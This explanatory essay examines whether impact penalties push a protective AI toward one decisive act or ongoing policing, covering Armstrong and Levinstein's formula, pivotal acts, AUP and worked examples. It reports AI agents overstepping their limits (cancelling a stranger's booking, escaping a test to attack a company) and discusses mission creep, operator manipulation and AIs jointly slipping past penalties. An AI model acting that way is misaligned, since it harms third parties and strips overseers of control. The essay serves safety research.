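# Do impact penalties favor one decisive intervention or continual small ones?

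## A protective AI's choice between one act and a standing guard

An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that makes it prefer plans that change the world less. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties as a safeguard for very capable AIs, and many of their examples are small tasks, such as making a few paperclips or filtering spam from an email account. Enormous tasks are a harder case. Suppose people order an AI to stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than humans and works against them, but also penalize the protective AI for changing the world.

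The AI could do this job in two broad ways. One is a decisive act, a single large intervention that removes the danger for good. The other is policing, in which the AI watches the projects that might produce a hostile superintelligence and intervenes slightly whenever one comes too close, for as long as the danger lasts. Writers on impact penalties have reached opposite conclusions about which such an AI would choose, and much of the disagreement depends on how the penalty counts impact.

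### Why penalize impact

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from the problem that an AI can follow ordinary instructions in disastrous ways. It could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The designers can add exceptions that forbid the AI to kill people, imprison them or reduce their free will, but the list has to grow with the AI's power, because each new ability opens new ways to go wrong.

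Incidents from 2026 fit this description fairly well. An AI agent asked to book gym classes cancelled another person's reservation to move its user up a waitlist. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and attacked another company to get the answers. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) compare the people who give such orders to King Midas, who could not list every restriction on his wish in advance. According to *AI Alignment*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, more rules may help, but nobody can predict every route that a capable agent might find.

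An impact penalty is an attempt to do without the list. Breaking into a company is a change in the world that the errand did not call for, and a general charge on change would discourage it even if nobody had thought to forbid it. (The gym booking is less clear. One cancelled reservation is a small change, and a coarse measure might miss it.)

Armstrong had sketched the idea in 2013, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, as a motivation in two pieces, a goal and a penalty. With Levinstein he wrote it as a formula:

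U = u − μR

The function u represents the AI's ordinary goal and rises as the AI does better at its errand. The penalty function R rises with the AI's impact on the world. The penalty strength μ (mu) sets how much each unit of impact counts against success. The AI maximizes U, which is u minus μ times R.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a ceiling that the AI can nearly reach easily. If u simply counts paperclips, a plan that turns a continent into factories earns trillions of points, enough to outweigh almost any impact penalty. A bounded u could instead run from 0 to 1, with a modest batch of paperclips bringing it close to 1. No plan could then gain more than 1 over doing nothing. With μ at 0.1, any plan whose impact exceeds 10 would score worse than doing nothing, however many paperclips it makes.

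R, by contrast, has no ceiling in their account: the more impact, the higher the charge. (One of the measures that they go on to propose is a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. A penalty of that kind needs a larger μ to do the same work.)

Even with a ceiling on u, an AI that has almost certainly succeeded can still raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999 by checking its work, building spares and guarding the result. Only the penalty can make it stop, by subtracting more than these efforts would add. The AI does nothing if μ is too high, and the penalty hardly restrains it if μ is too low.

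Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might skip the useful range and lead to dangerous behavior. Naiff and Goel (2023), whose review *Low-impact agency* uses the same formula in different notation, add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

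*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids trading success against impact by strictly ranking a term for caution and reversibility above the task. The AI pursues its task only among the options that do best on the safety terms, so no amount of success can make up for extra impact.

Penalties that work can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do one another favors at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors cut the rate of harm in cases set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents granted favors from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty, however, applied to harm rather than to change as such. It relied on a judgment of what counts as harm, which Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid having to spell out.

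### The baseline

R measures impact by comparing the world with a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make this precise, they imagine that the AI's start signal passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate how the world would probably go if the signal got through and if the gas blocked it. The more the two forecasts differ in ways that matter, the larger R is.

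*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual approach to side effects as defining a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalizing departures from it. Other baselines create different incentives.

This baseline is awkward for a protective AI. If somebody would build a hostile superintelligence in the AI's absence, preventing it is a vast departure from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which people want an AI to aim a laser that will deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the Earth is a large impact.

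Their solution is to divide the job between two AIs, one calculating the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical one. Each evaluates its choice only for the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so neither AI expects to have much impact, yet together they hit the asteroid. The trick fails if the AIs are robots that can move about and see each other running, so it may well fail for a guard that has to watch the whole world.

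A protective AI with an impact penalty will act only if its designers exempt the intended result from the penalty or make the penalty weak enough to permit the action. Nobody has a general way to write an exemption that covers the intended result but not the consequences that follow from it.

### Pivotal acts, task AIs and sovereigns

The idea of a decisive act comes largely from the older notion of a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that ensure a win for humanity or drastically raise its chances. One of the entry's examples is a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer does not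 qualify because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

The entry compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A joker that permanently keeps any ace from turning up changes the whole game, whereas a card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no real difference.

This definition classifies an act by its results, however many interventions produce them. A guard that prevented every disaster for centuries would achieve about as much as a single decisive act. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. So a pivotal act need not be a single intervention, and showing that the world needs a pivotal act does not show that one big intervention is the way to get it.

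In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction between genies and sovereigns. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*, written for a reading group on the book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Genies are now more commonly called task AIs.

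Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe. Its orders are limited in scope, so it can complete them with a bounded amount of effort. It can ask its users questions before and during the work. It also needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The drawback is a continuing moral hazard, because the people who give the orders face the temptation to misuse the AI for as long as they have it.

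A decisive act easily fits the pattern of a task AI, and much of its appeal is that the job can end. Policing is harder to classify. An AI that has a standing goal of preventing hostile superintelligence and decides for itself whom to watch and when to intervene looks a lot like a sovereign. But its users could instead give it a new order each month and let each one expire. The AI might do exactly the same things either way, but under monthly orders its users would decide whether the work continues. Bostrom considered the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one.

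*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a standing guard. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a massive force of robots. It would hold off runaway technological change while humanity worked out what sort of future it wanted, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny is meant to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to block any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its other goals. Because those goals are so broad, a great many technologies could count as threats. Goertzel's proposal does include restraints, among them a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance.

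The worry here is mission creep, the gradual growth of an agent's activity beyond its original job. An AI that began by inspecting a few laboratories might go on to supervise chip factories, then universities, then the politicians who wanted to cut its powers, and each step could look like a reasonable part of the job.

People who would give governments the protective job have to guard against the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let states act against a country developing superintelligence, with military force as a last resort. According to its notes, any force should stop once the threat is clearly gone, and the parties must review such actions for abuse.

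### A numerical example

A small example makes the choice precise. Its numbers are made up for illustration and come from no published source.

- The danger of a hostile superintelligence lasts for 100 periods.
- A decisive act has an impact of 60, once.
- Policing has an impact of 1 in each period.
- For now, both options protect people equally well.

These figures cover only the effects each method has on the world while producing the result they share, a world without a hostile superintelligence. They leave out that result, on the assumption that the designers managed to exempt it from the penalty.

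Both options protect equally well, so u is the same for both and the AI's choice depends entirely on μR. Armstrong and Levinstein's equation does not specify how R should compare a hundred small impacts with one large one, so the equation alone does not determine the choice. They do warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one of them did.

Assuming that the single act and the standing guard protect equally well is a big simplification. The act might fail outright, or work for 30 periods and then wear off, and the guard might miss a project in period 73. The assumption isolates the effect of the penalty, but it is the first one to drop when deciding what to build.

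### What the AI prefers and what is safer

The option that the penalty makes the AI prefer is not necessarily the safer one for people. The AI's preference follows from u, μ, R and the baseline, so anyone who knew all four could in principle calculate it. Safety depends on what happens to people, including much that R may measure badly or not at all.

Naiff and Goel describe impact and utility (how good or bad an outcome is) as correlated but distinct. In their example, an AI restrains a person it expects to commit a crime, which has high impact but debatable utility, perhaps only slightly positive. A policing AI would repeatedly face similar decisions about laboratories, and a low impact score would not show that it had decided well.

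Small steps can also lead somewhere bad. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Alexander Turner, who has designed an impact penalty, grants that it isn't clear how such penalties would help prevent "gradually drifting off the rails". If every step is small enough to pass, the penalty may never stop the AI from moving in a bad direction.

The same gap affects the decisive act. A penalty might favor the act because it disturbs the world less than a century of interference would, or because R leaves out most of what the act destroys. The AI would make the same choice in both cases, but people would have reason to be glad of it only in the first.

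## The case for one limited act

The argument for using an AI to perform a single act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. He developed it in the mid-2010s on Arbital's alignment pages. He suspected that a safe sovereign might be impossibly hard to build, and he wanted something more modest that would still change humanity's prospects. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he reported that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AIs.

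He was arguing about what people should build, not predicting that an impact penalty would lead an AI to prefer one act to many.

### Which task makes an AI safer to build

It is easy to build a safe AI that makes no difference. Arbital cites Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A more serious example is a sealed machine that searches for proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A second program checks each proof and discards it, so people learn only that the theorem has a proof. The machine has almost no way to harm anyone, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning which theorems are provable.

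Yudkowsky's central question for limited AI is therefore which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI could do only that act. The question is hard because most interesting tasks need general intelligence, and many interesting goals depend on complicated human values. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* lists the search for such a task as an open problem. The task might, for instance, have a result that is exceptionally easy to specify, or suit an AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself.

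He did not expect this to make the job easy. By Arbital's estimate, moving from a sovereign to a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected on the same site that such an AI would need people to make all its medium- and long-term decisions, which would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that usually predicts what its users would tell it to do and only occasionally asks them. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people that well is probably much harder than, for example, getting a cautious AI to make a burrito without working out how burrito-making AIs would affect society.

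Christiano's objection is weaker against a single act because it needs few orders. A century of policing would need many orders, or else an AI that guesses what its users would have wanted.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital gives an example of what a suitable act might look like. Suppose an AI can design and build molecular-scale machines, but its designers have restricted it from modeling human minds in much detail. People order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as fast simulations with as little error as possible. The AI has to work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. Its users then use the device to upload about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

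At that speed a researcher would live through a century in less than four days. If the nearest rival project were six months behind, each of the fifty would have about 5,000 years to think and check the work before the rival caught up.

The AI's part ends with the uploads. The researchers would still have to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they might fail. Arbital still counts the upload as pivotal because it changes the odds so much. If good superintelligences are the red aces in a deck of cards and bad ones are the black aces, the upload might raise the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. These would also be the only uploads in the world, whereas a theorem-proving machine would add a little to a large body of mathematics that others were already advancing.

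The example sensibly has the AI do the engineering while the researchers think about what people value. An AI that knows little about minds is also less able to manipulate the people who operate it.

But the same restriction makes the engineering harder. The AI must be told what counts as a faithful simulation, so that the simulated person does not turn out psychotic, and Arbital lists this as a separate problem. This AI could not test whether a simulation is faithful by running a trial brain and talking to it.

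### The least dangerous thinking

Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that, with the first very capable AIs, each small increase in power brings a small increase in danger. It concludes that the first such AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world six months later.

Under this principle, the best plan is the "least dangerous" one, meaning the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer risky physical actions.

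Suppose, as an invented comparison, that one plan is to persuade every government to close its AI projects and the other is to build the brain scanner. The scanner might well be safer, even though it requires molecular machines, which sound much more dangerous than talking. The AI could spend most of its effort on physics and biology. To persuade governments, it would need detailed models of thousands of people and great skill at changing their minds, and it could use the same skill on its operators.

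The principle also applies to the AI's internal workings. Arbital's example of a dangerous kind of thought is searching every possible field for strategies to reach a goal. An AI may sometimes need to do this, so its designers should keep most searches within one field and make wider searches rare, visible, and subject to operator approval.

An impact penalty measures changes in the world, not how well the AI must understand its operators. A plan that changes very little might still require the AI to understand them better than they understand themselves.

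The principle somewhat favors a single act over policing. A guard has to keep predicting what rival researchers, and perhaps their governments, will do next, so it may need to do a dangerous kind of thinking repeatedly. But inspecting laboratories might require a much less capable AI than designing molecular machines does. In that case the guard could be the minimal choice, so the answer depends on the particular act and guard.

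Limiting an AI's abilities is also hard. Arbital's *Limited AGI* proposes that designers keep the AI from running a dangerous search at all, instead of trying to make sure that the search gives a good answer. But a general AI does not have separate handmade parts for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers cannot simply make one part strong and the other weak. More power and resources also help with almost any goal, which gives the AI an incentive to acquire them, and designers would have to counter that incentive throughout the system.

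### Taskishness and what the penalty adds

Yudkowsky calls a goal "taskish" if an AI can satisfy it as fully as possible with limited effort in a limited space and time. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains the idea with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop.

Suppose that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. A broomstick that maximizes this score keeps adding buckets, because its camera might be faulty and another bucket makes it a little surer that the cauldron is full enough. So a top score does not make a maximizer stop, even when the goal looks taskish because it also has a deadline and concerns only one cauldron.

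The remedy is to stop the broomstick from maximizing. It could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, carry it out, and do no more. Extra effort would no longer make a plan count as better.

The new rule still permits flooding the workshop, because that also fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability. It even permits a plan that destroys the world after 1 p.m. Taskishness removes the AI's reason to go too far, but the designers need an impact penalty or something like it to rule out plans that go too far anyway.

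"Make sure that nobody ever builds a hostile superintelligence" is not a taskish order, because the AI could always do more. "Scan these fifty people by December" is much closer to one. Monthly policing orders might also be taskish if each asked only for, say, a 95% chance of catching a dangerous project. So taskishness is an argument only against giving an AI an open-ended order to stand guard.

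Low impact is one of several precautions that Yudkowsky later listed in a work of fiction about a civilization that plans a limited AI for emergencies. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a repost of that list, summarizes it as fourteen principles, with taskishness first. Under these principles, operators should do vital pieces of thinking themselves where they can, and the AI should build off-switches into its machines and plans. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, he had invented low impact as a principle of this kind.

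His list requires an upper limit on the impact penalty, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein set no limit on their penalty, R. Without a limit, a tiny chance of an enormous impact can outweigh everything else. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a proposed formula that divided by a quantity that could come very close to zero, and Yudkowsky objected to that denominator. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on making extremely improbable disasters even less probable.

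The same page describes a modest role for the penalty. If people order an AI to paint all cars pink, the penalty should make it use ordinary paint rather than tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. The penalty isn't meant to determine whether the cars should be pink.

The brain scanner works the same way. In the formula U = u − μR, the goal u would reward the AI for scanning the fifty researchers. Watching rival laboratories would earn it nothing, so it would have no reason to compare the scanner with a century of policing. People would have made that choice when they wrote u. The penalty μR would only affect how the AI builds the scanner, for example by favoring one building full of equipment over machines that spread across a continent. (The designers would also have to keep the success itself from counting as impact.)

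Arbital suggests a fallback in case nobody can make the penalty work automatically. The AI could use its impact measure to sort a plan's effects by size and ask its operators about the large ones before acting. People might have time to review that list carefully for a single act.

### Two AIs aim a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example also starts with an act that people have chosen. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, so they split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob, and calculate each one's penalty as if the other were off.

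Alice's job is to output the correct x-coordinate. Alice measures its own impact by comparing two worlds in which Bob is off. If Alice is off as well, nobody aims the laser and the asteroid hits the Earth. If Alice is on, the x-coordinate is right but the y-coordinate is missing, so the laser misses and the asteroid still hits. The two worlds are almost identical, so Alice can get full marks for the coordinate with almost no penalty.

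Alice may be nearly certain that Bob is on, but this makes no difference, because Alice's goal gives little or no weight to worlds where Bob is on. Bob works out the y-coordinate in the same way. When both are running, the laser hits the asteroid.

The penalty still discourages the dangers that the designers worry about. If Alice escaped and took over the world, or hid something harmful in the coordinate, the impact would be large even with Bob off.

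If Alice and Bob are robots in the same control room, the method fails because Alice has to act as though Bob were off while watching Bob work, which it can do only by inventing more and more complicated explanations of what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein call the likely behavior undefined. The robots might not aim the laser at all, and nobody could rely on them to keep their impact low.

They consider a repair in which each AI learns general rules for the case where the other is off, such as "don't take over the world", and builds a helper that follows those rules when both are on. But one possible rule is to do nothing if the other AI is off and start a nuclear war if it is on. This rule has no impact in the case the AI learns from. People can see that it is contrived, but nobody has an easy way to define the difference between contrived and natural rules.

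Armstrong also noticed the reverse problem. If two AIs share a job and either would take over all of it if the other stopped, each can conclude that its own work makes almost no difference. Together they could have a vast impact without either being penalized for it.

The laser is an unusually convenient case because people had already reduced the problem to two numbers that the AIs could calculate separately. The parts of a brain scanner, however, would have to work together, and its builders would want to test them together, which would give the AIs many chances to notice each other.

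### Is any pivotal act weak enough to be safe?

Yudkowsky himself later raised a serious objection to the hope behind limited AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he still holds that somebody must use a powerful AI for a pivotal act while few groups have such an AI. But he denies that there is a "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop every other AI from destroying the world but that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. He argues that nobody has named one because none exists.

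If an act were that easy, people could do it now without the AI. If they cannot, it is because other people with similar abilities would stop them. They would then have to rely on an AI that can find solutions they could not, and he does not think weakness alone would make such an AI safe.

His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He does not recommend this. The AI would have to send tiny machines through a complicated world to find and destroy the chips, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take.

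He also doubts that the AI could practice the act. Engineers can let an AI fail at a safe task a million times, but they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. So what it learned in safe training would have to hold up in a very different and dangerous situation. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown.

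This weakens the case for one act less than it first seems to. The AI in the upload example was limited but not weak, since it could already build molecular machines. The minimality principle is to choose the least dangerous plan that is good enough, and that plan can still be very dangerous if all the others are too. In the same essay, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

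The objection does undermine the idea that most of the safety will come from choosing the right task. His claim that no weak act exists rests on a general argument and on years of failed searching, so a clever proposal could still refute it. Arbital allowed for such a discovery in its discussion of the theorem-proving machine, but relying on one would be a poor plan.

### The dispute over the term

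Arbital asks people not to stretch the term "pivotal act". In its example, a researcher who wants an AI safety grant writes about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI, but almost anything is relevant by that standard. The strict definition is meant to keep attention on actions that would change the outcome by themselves.

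In the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon complained that people were using the term for anything that delays powerful AI by a few years. One commenter on the post argued that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time, so six years would be enough for a plan that needed six years. The commenter preferred acts that let people delay for as long as necessary, since predictions of how many years a problem will take are often wrong.

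Another commenter wanted to drop the term altogether, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to dream up heroic deeds. In the critic's example, armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor, but most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from layers of defense that keep one failure from causing another. AI might similarly become safer without any single event that people recognize as decisive, as developers find that well-behaved systems also perform better.

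Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, defended the term. He did not believe that the world of 2022 could reach a good future through a smooth process, without major, deliberate actions. He argued that general rules about complex systems don't show when a situation is an exception, and that powerful AI is new enough to be one. He also thought that naming a concrete act makes people face tradeoffs they can avoid while their plans are vague.

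The critic answered that Bensinger had conflated two claims. One is that no gradual path to safety exists, which the critic found highly implausible. The other is that people will not follow such a path without deliberate effort, which is quite believable but does not require a single great event.

The critic seems right about this. Bensinger's defense makes a good case that someone has to act deliberately and do enough. It takes further argument to show that this should be a single act, and still more to show that an AI should perform it. Raemon took a middle position that keeps the useful part of the idea: many plans sound helpful but would not get humanity out of danger even if people carried out all of them, so it is worth asking whether a set of plans would be enough. Raemon also thinks people who dislike the term should stop using it rather than water it down.

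### From an AI's act to a ban by governments

Yudkowsky and MIRI now ask instead for the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on research that might make it possible to build such AI without a catastrophe. It made the halt one of its goals in 2023. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was part of the effort to raise the alarm.

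In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research scientists say they believe that if anyone developed smarter-than-human AI this decade, it would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) again presented an international ban on developing superintelligence as the right response, citing its governance team's November 2025 work.

So their public plan is no longer for a developer to build a powerful AI and have it perform a pivotal act, but they do not seem to have renounced the older reasoning. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), that it would be great to have a superintelligence one day if people could really steer it. He also worried about how much power it would give whoever controlled it.

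In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had already described an exception that resembles the new plan. He wrote that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI now wants something much closer to that worldwide halt. Governments would have to enforce it until people knew how to build such an AI safely, so it would be a kind of policing, done by people instead of the protective AI.

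## The argument that summing impact favors one large act

In the brain scanner example, people would pick the act for the AI. A protective AI with the broader order to prevent a hostile superintelligence would have to pick its own method, and simple arithmetic suggests that it would pick a decisive act. If the penalty R adds up the impact of everything the AI does, policing adds a little in every period for as long as the danger lasts. The decisive act adds a lot, but only once, so if the danger lasts long enough, it adds less in total than policing.

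### The break-even point

In the example with 100 periods of danger, policing has a summed impact of 100 and the decisive act has an impact of 60, so the AI chooses the act.

More generally, let p be the impact of one period of policing, T the number of periods and D the impact of the act. Policing has a total impact of pT, so the AI prefers the act whenever T is greater than D/p. Here D/p is 60, so the AI would police if the danger lasted 59 periods and perform the act if it lasted 61.

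Modest changes to the facts can therefore reverse the choice. If people first switched the AI on with 50 periods of danger left, policing would have a total impact of 50, and the AI would police. It would also police for the full 100 periods if better methods halved the impact of each inspection.

The argument is most worrying when the danger has no end date. The total impact of policing then grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds that of any single act with a finite impact, even an impact of a million. Nobody can say with much confidence when the danger of a hostile superintelligence would be over.

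Summing impact favors one large act because the act makes later interventions unnecessary. This advantage shrinks if the act's effect wears off. The sum does not favor large changes in themselves, since one change of 60 and sixty changes of 1 have the same total.

The penalty strength μ multiplies both totals, so it does not affect which is smaller, but it does affect whether either option beats doing nothing. Suppose success is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. With μ at 0.005, the act scores 0.7 and policing scores 0.5. With μ at 0.0125, the act still scores 0.25, but policing scores −0.25, so the AI would rather do nothing than police. Above about 0.0167, it would not perform the act either. Designers who raised μ in the hope of gentler behavior would therefore rule out policing first, and between about 0.01 and 0.0167 the decisive act would be the only option that beat doing nothing.

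The argument also assumes that the AI must choose between policing and the act at the start. Suppose the danger is equally likely to last 20 periods or 200. Policing to the end has an expected impact of 110, and acting at once has an impact of 60. A third plan is to police for 20 periods and perform the act only if the danger remains. Its expected impact is 20 plus half of 60, or 50, which is less than either. An AI that can wait may therefore have a reason to begin with policing even when the sum seems to favor the act, though in this example it still performs the act half the time.

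### Discounting later impact

Many AI objectives give less weight to later events. With a discount factor d, an impact one period from now counts d times as much as the same impact today, an impact two periods from now counts d² times as much, and so on. The discounted total for 100 periods of policing is

1 + d + d² + … + d⁹⁹ = (1 − d¹⁰⁰)/(1 − d)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for policing is about 63.4. That is far less than the undiscounted 100 but still more than the act's 60, so the AI performs the act. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty for policing is only about 19.9, so the AI chooses policing. The choice flips at a discount factor of about 0.989.

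Discounting also removes the problem of the endless danger. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, policing forever at an impact of 1 per period would have a total impact of only 20. The penalty would then favor gentle policing over any single act with an impact of more than 20.

The result depends heavily on the discount factor, which designers might choose for unrelated reasons, and just as much on the length of the period it applies to. With a factor of 0.95 per year, the AI gives some weight to what it does decades from now. With the same factor per day, an intervention ninety days away counts about a hundredth as much as one today.

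Discounting is also a poor way to make an AI gentle, because it shrinks the penalty for delayed damage. Suppose an act protected people at once but did its damage 50 periods later. If the AI discounts damage according to when it happens, a discount factor of 0.95 per period reduces the penalty for an impact of 60 to about 4.6, so the AI would prefer this act to policing.

### How AUP adds up impact

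Alexander Turner's penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has a definite rule for combining many actions. AUP measures impact as change in the AI's ability to achieve a range of goals. Making one paperclip barely changes what else the AI could do with its time and energy, while turning the planet into paperclips changes it enormously.

The AI works out the penalty for a plan one action at a time. In Turner's example, the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. For the first action, the AI compares opening the door and then waiting with waiting the whole time. For the second, it compares opening the door, walking and then waiting with opening the door and then waiting. The third comparison works the same way. In each case the AI estimates how well it could pursue each goal afterwards and takes the size of the difference, so gains and losses in ability both count as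 impact. It then adds up the three results. (Turner also scales the sum, which turns it into a budget.)

He had a good reason for penalizing each action separately. If only the net change counted, an AI could do something drastic and then cancel it out. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. A penalty on the net change in the death rate would be zero, but a penalty on each action would count both the cure and the killings.

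Turner's rule also counts past penalties. Suppose that pressing a button has a small penalty and a fair chance of advancing the AI's goal. An AI that counts only future penalties might press it forever if it kept being unlucky, because one more press would always seem worthwhile. Turner therefore adds the penalties the AI has already incurred to every plan except doing nothing. For a protective AI that has policed for 40 periods, this adds 40 to the penalty for both further policing and a decisive act. The choice between those two stays the same, but doing nothing becomes more attractive.

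A penalty summed over actions can depend on what counts as one action. An inspection, for example, might be a single action or ten thousand small movements. Turner showed that scoring the same plan in finer steps never lowers its total penalty. The proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

Suppose the AI's ability to achieve some goal starts at 10, rises to 16 halfway through a plan and ends at 12. The plan has an impact of 2 if it is graded as one action, but 10 if it is graded as two, with 6 for the rise and 4 for the fall. If the ability had climbed from 10 to 11 to 12, the impact would have been 2 either way.

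So an AI cannot lower the penalty for a decisive act by describing it as a thousand harmless steps. Turner compared two gradings of one plan, so the result doesn't show that many small interventions always receive at least as large a total penalty as one large one. Policing and a decisive act are different plans that take the world through different states, and the triangle inequality does not determine which has the larger total.

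Policing could incur a large penalty under AUP if the AI repeatedly gains power and gives it up. Suppose that in each inspection the AI takes over a laboratory's computers, which raises its abilities by 1, and then hands them back. AUP counts 1 for taking them and 1 for returning them. The total penalty for a hundred inspections is 200, although the AI ends up no more powerful than it was at the start.

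Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 penalty that treats such changes differently. At each step, the AI receives a penalty for any increase in the distance between the world and the baseline and a credit for any decrease. Over a whole plan, the intermediate terms cancel and only the final state matters. A hundred inspections that left no trace would incur no penalty, whereas a decisive act that left a permanent difference of 60 would incur a penalty of 60, before any discounting, so the AI would choose the inspections.

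Both penalties add up a number for each step, so summing alone does not explain why a penalty would favor one large act. The argument holds only if later reversals do not cancel earlier changes in the sum. Designers could avoid such a sum by giving credit for reversals, but the AI in the cancer example would then earn credit for the killings.

### A fixed charge for acting at all

Some penalties might include a fixed amount for every action, however small. Designers could add it to discourage an AI from acting, or it could arise because any intervention alerts people and changes their plans. AUP, which measures impact in units of a tiny reference action such as making one paperclip, applies a fixed penalty when that action appears to have no impact. The AI then gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01. Because the goal can never be worth more than 1, the AI does nothing.

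A smaller charge would let the AI act but make it reluctant to act often. Suppose the charge is c per action and the decisive act now has an impact of 150. Without the charge, policing has the lower penalty, at 100 compared with 150. With it, the penalty is 100 + 100c for policing and 150 + c for the act, so the act's penalty is lower when c is above 50/99, or about 0.51.

This seems worse than the original argument. In the first example, the AI chose the act because it disturbed the world less in total, at least as the penalty measured it. Here the AI chooses an act that disturbs the world 50% more than policing would, because it can finish in one action.

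Economists study the same effect under the name "lumpy adjustment". A shop that pays a fixed fee for each delivery should not reorder every day. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that, under fairly general conditions, the shop's best rule depends on two numbers, s and S. When the stock falls to s or below, the shop orders enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise it orders nothing. Without the fee, it would top up its stock every period. In *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*, Iglehart (1963) extended the result to a shop that stays open forever and found similar rules when deliveries arrive late.

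Caplin and Leahy's *Economic theory and the world of practice* (2010) traces the model to a 1951 paper by Arrow, Harris and Marschak on how much stock businesses and armed forces should keep. The model has since become a standard tool well beyond inventories. Caplin and Leahy's *How Important Is Discrete Adjustment in Aggregate Fluctuations?* applies it to building factories and buying cars. Most people don't change their car whenever their investments rise or fall, but let it deteriorate and eventually replace it.

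Whether an impact penalty favors one large act or many small ones depends heavily on the penalty's shape. Rothschild (1971), in *On the Cost of Adjustment*, criticized economists' models that used convex costs, which make a gradual change cheaper than a sudden one. A convex impact penalty would similarly push a protective AI toward small steps.

Control engineers have a related result. In *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014) looked for controls that reach a target by a deadline while doing nothing for as much of the time as possible. Cars that switch off their engines at red lights and trains that coast between stations work on this principle. Under certain conditions the best control is "bang-off-bang", which means the controller uses either full force or none. *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the same pattern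 holds when engineers are uncertain about how the system behaves.

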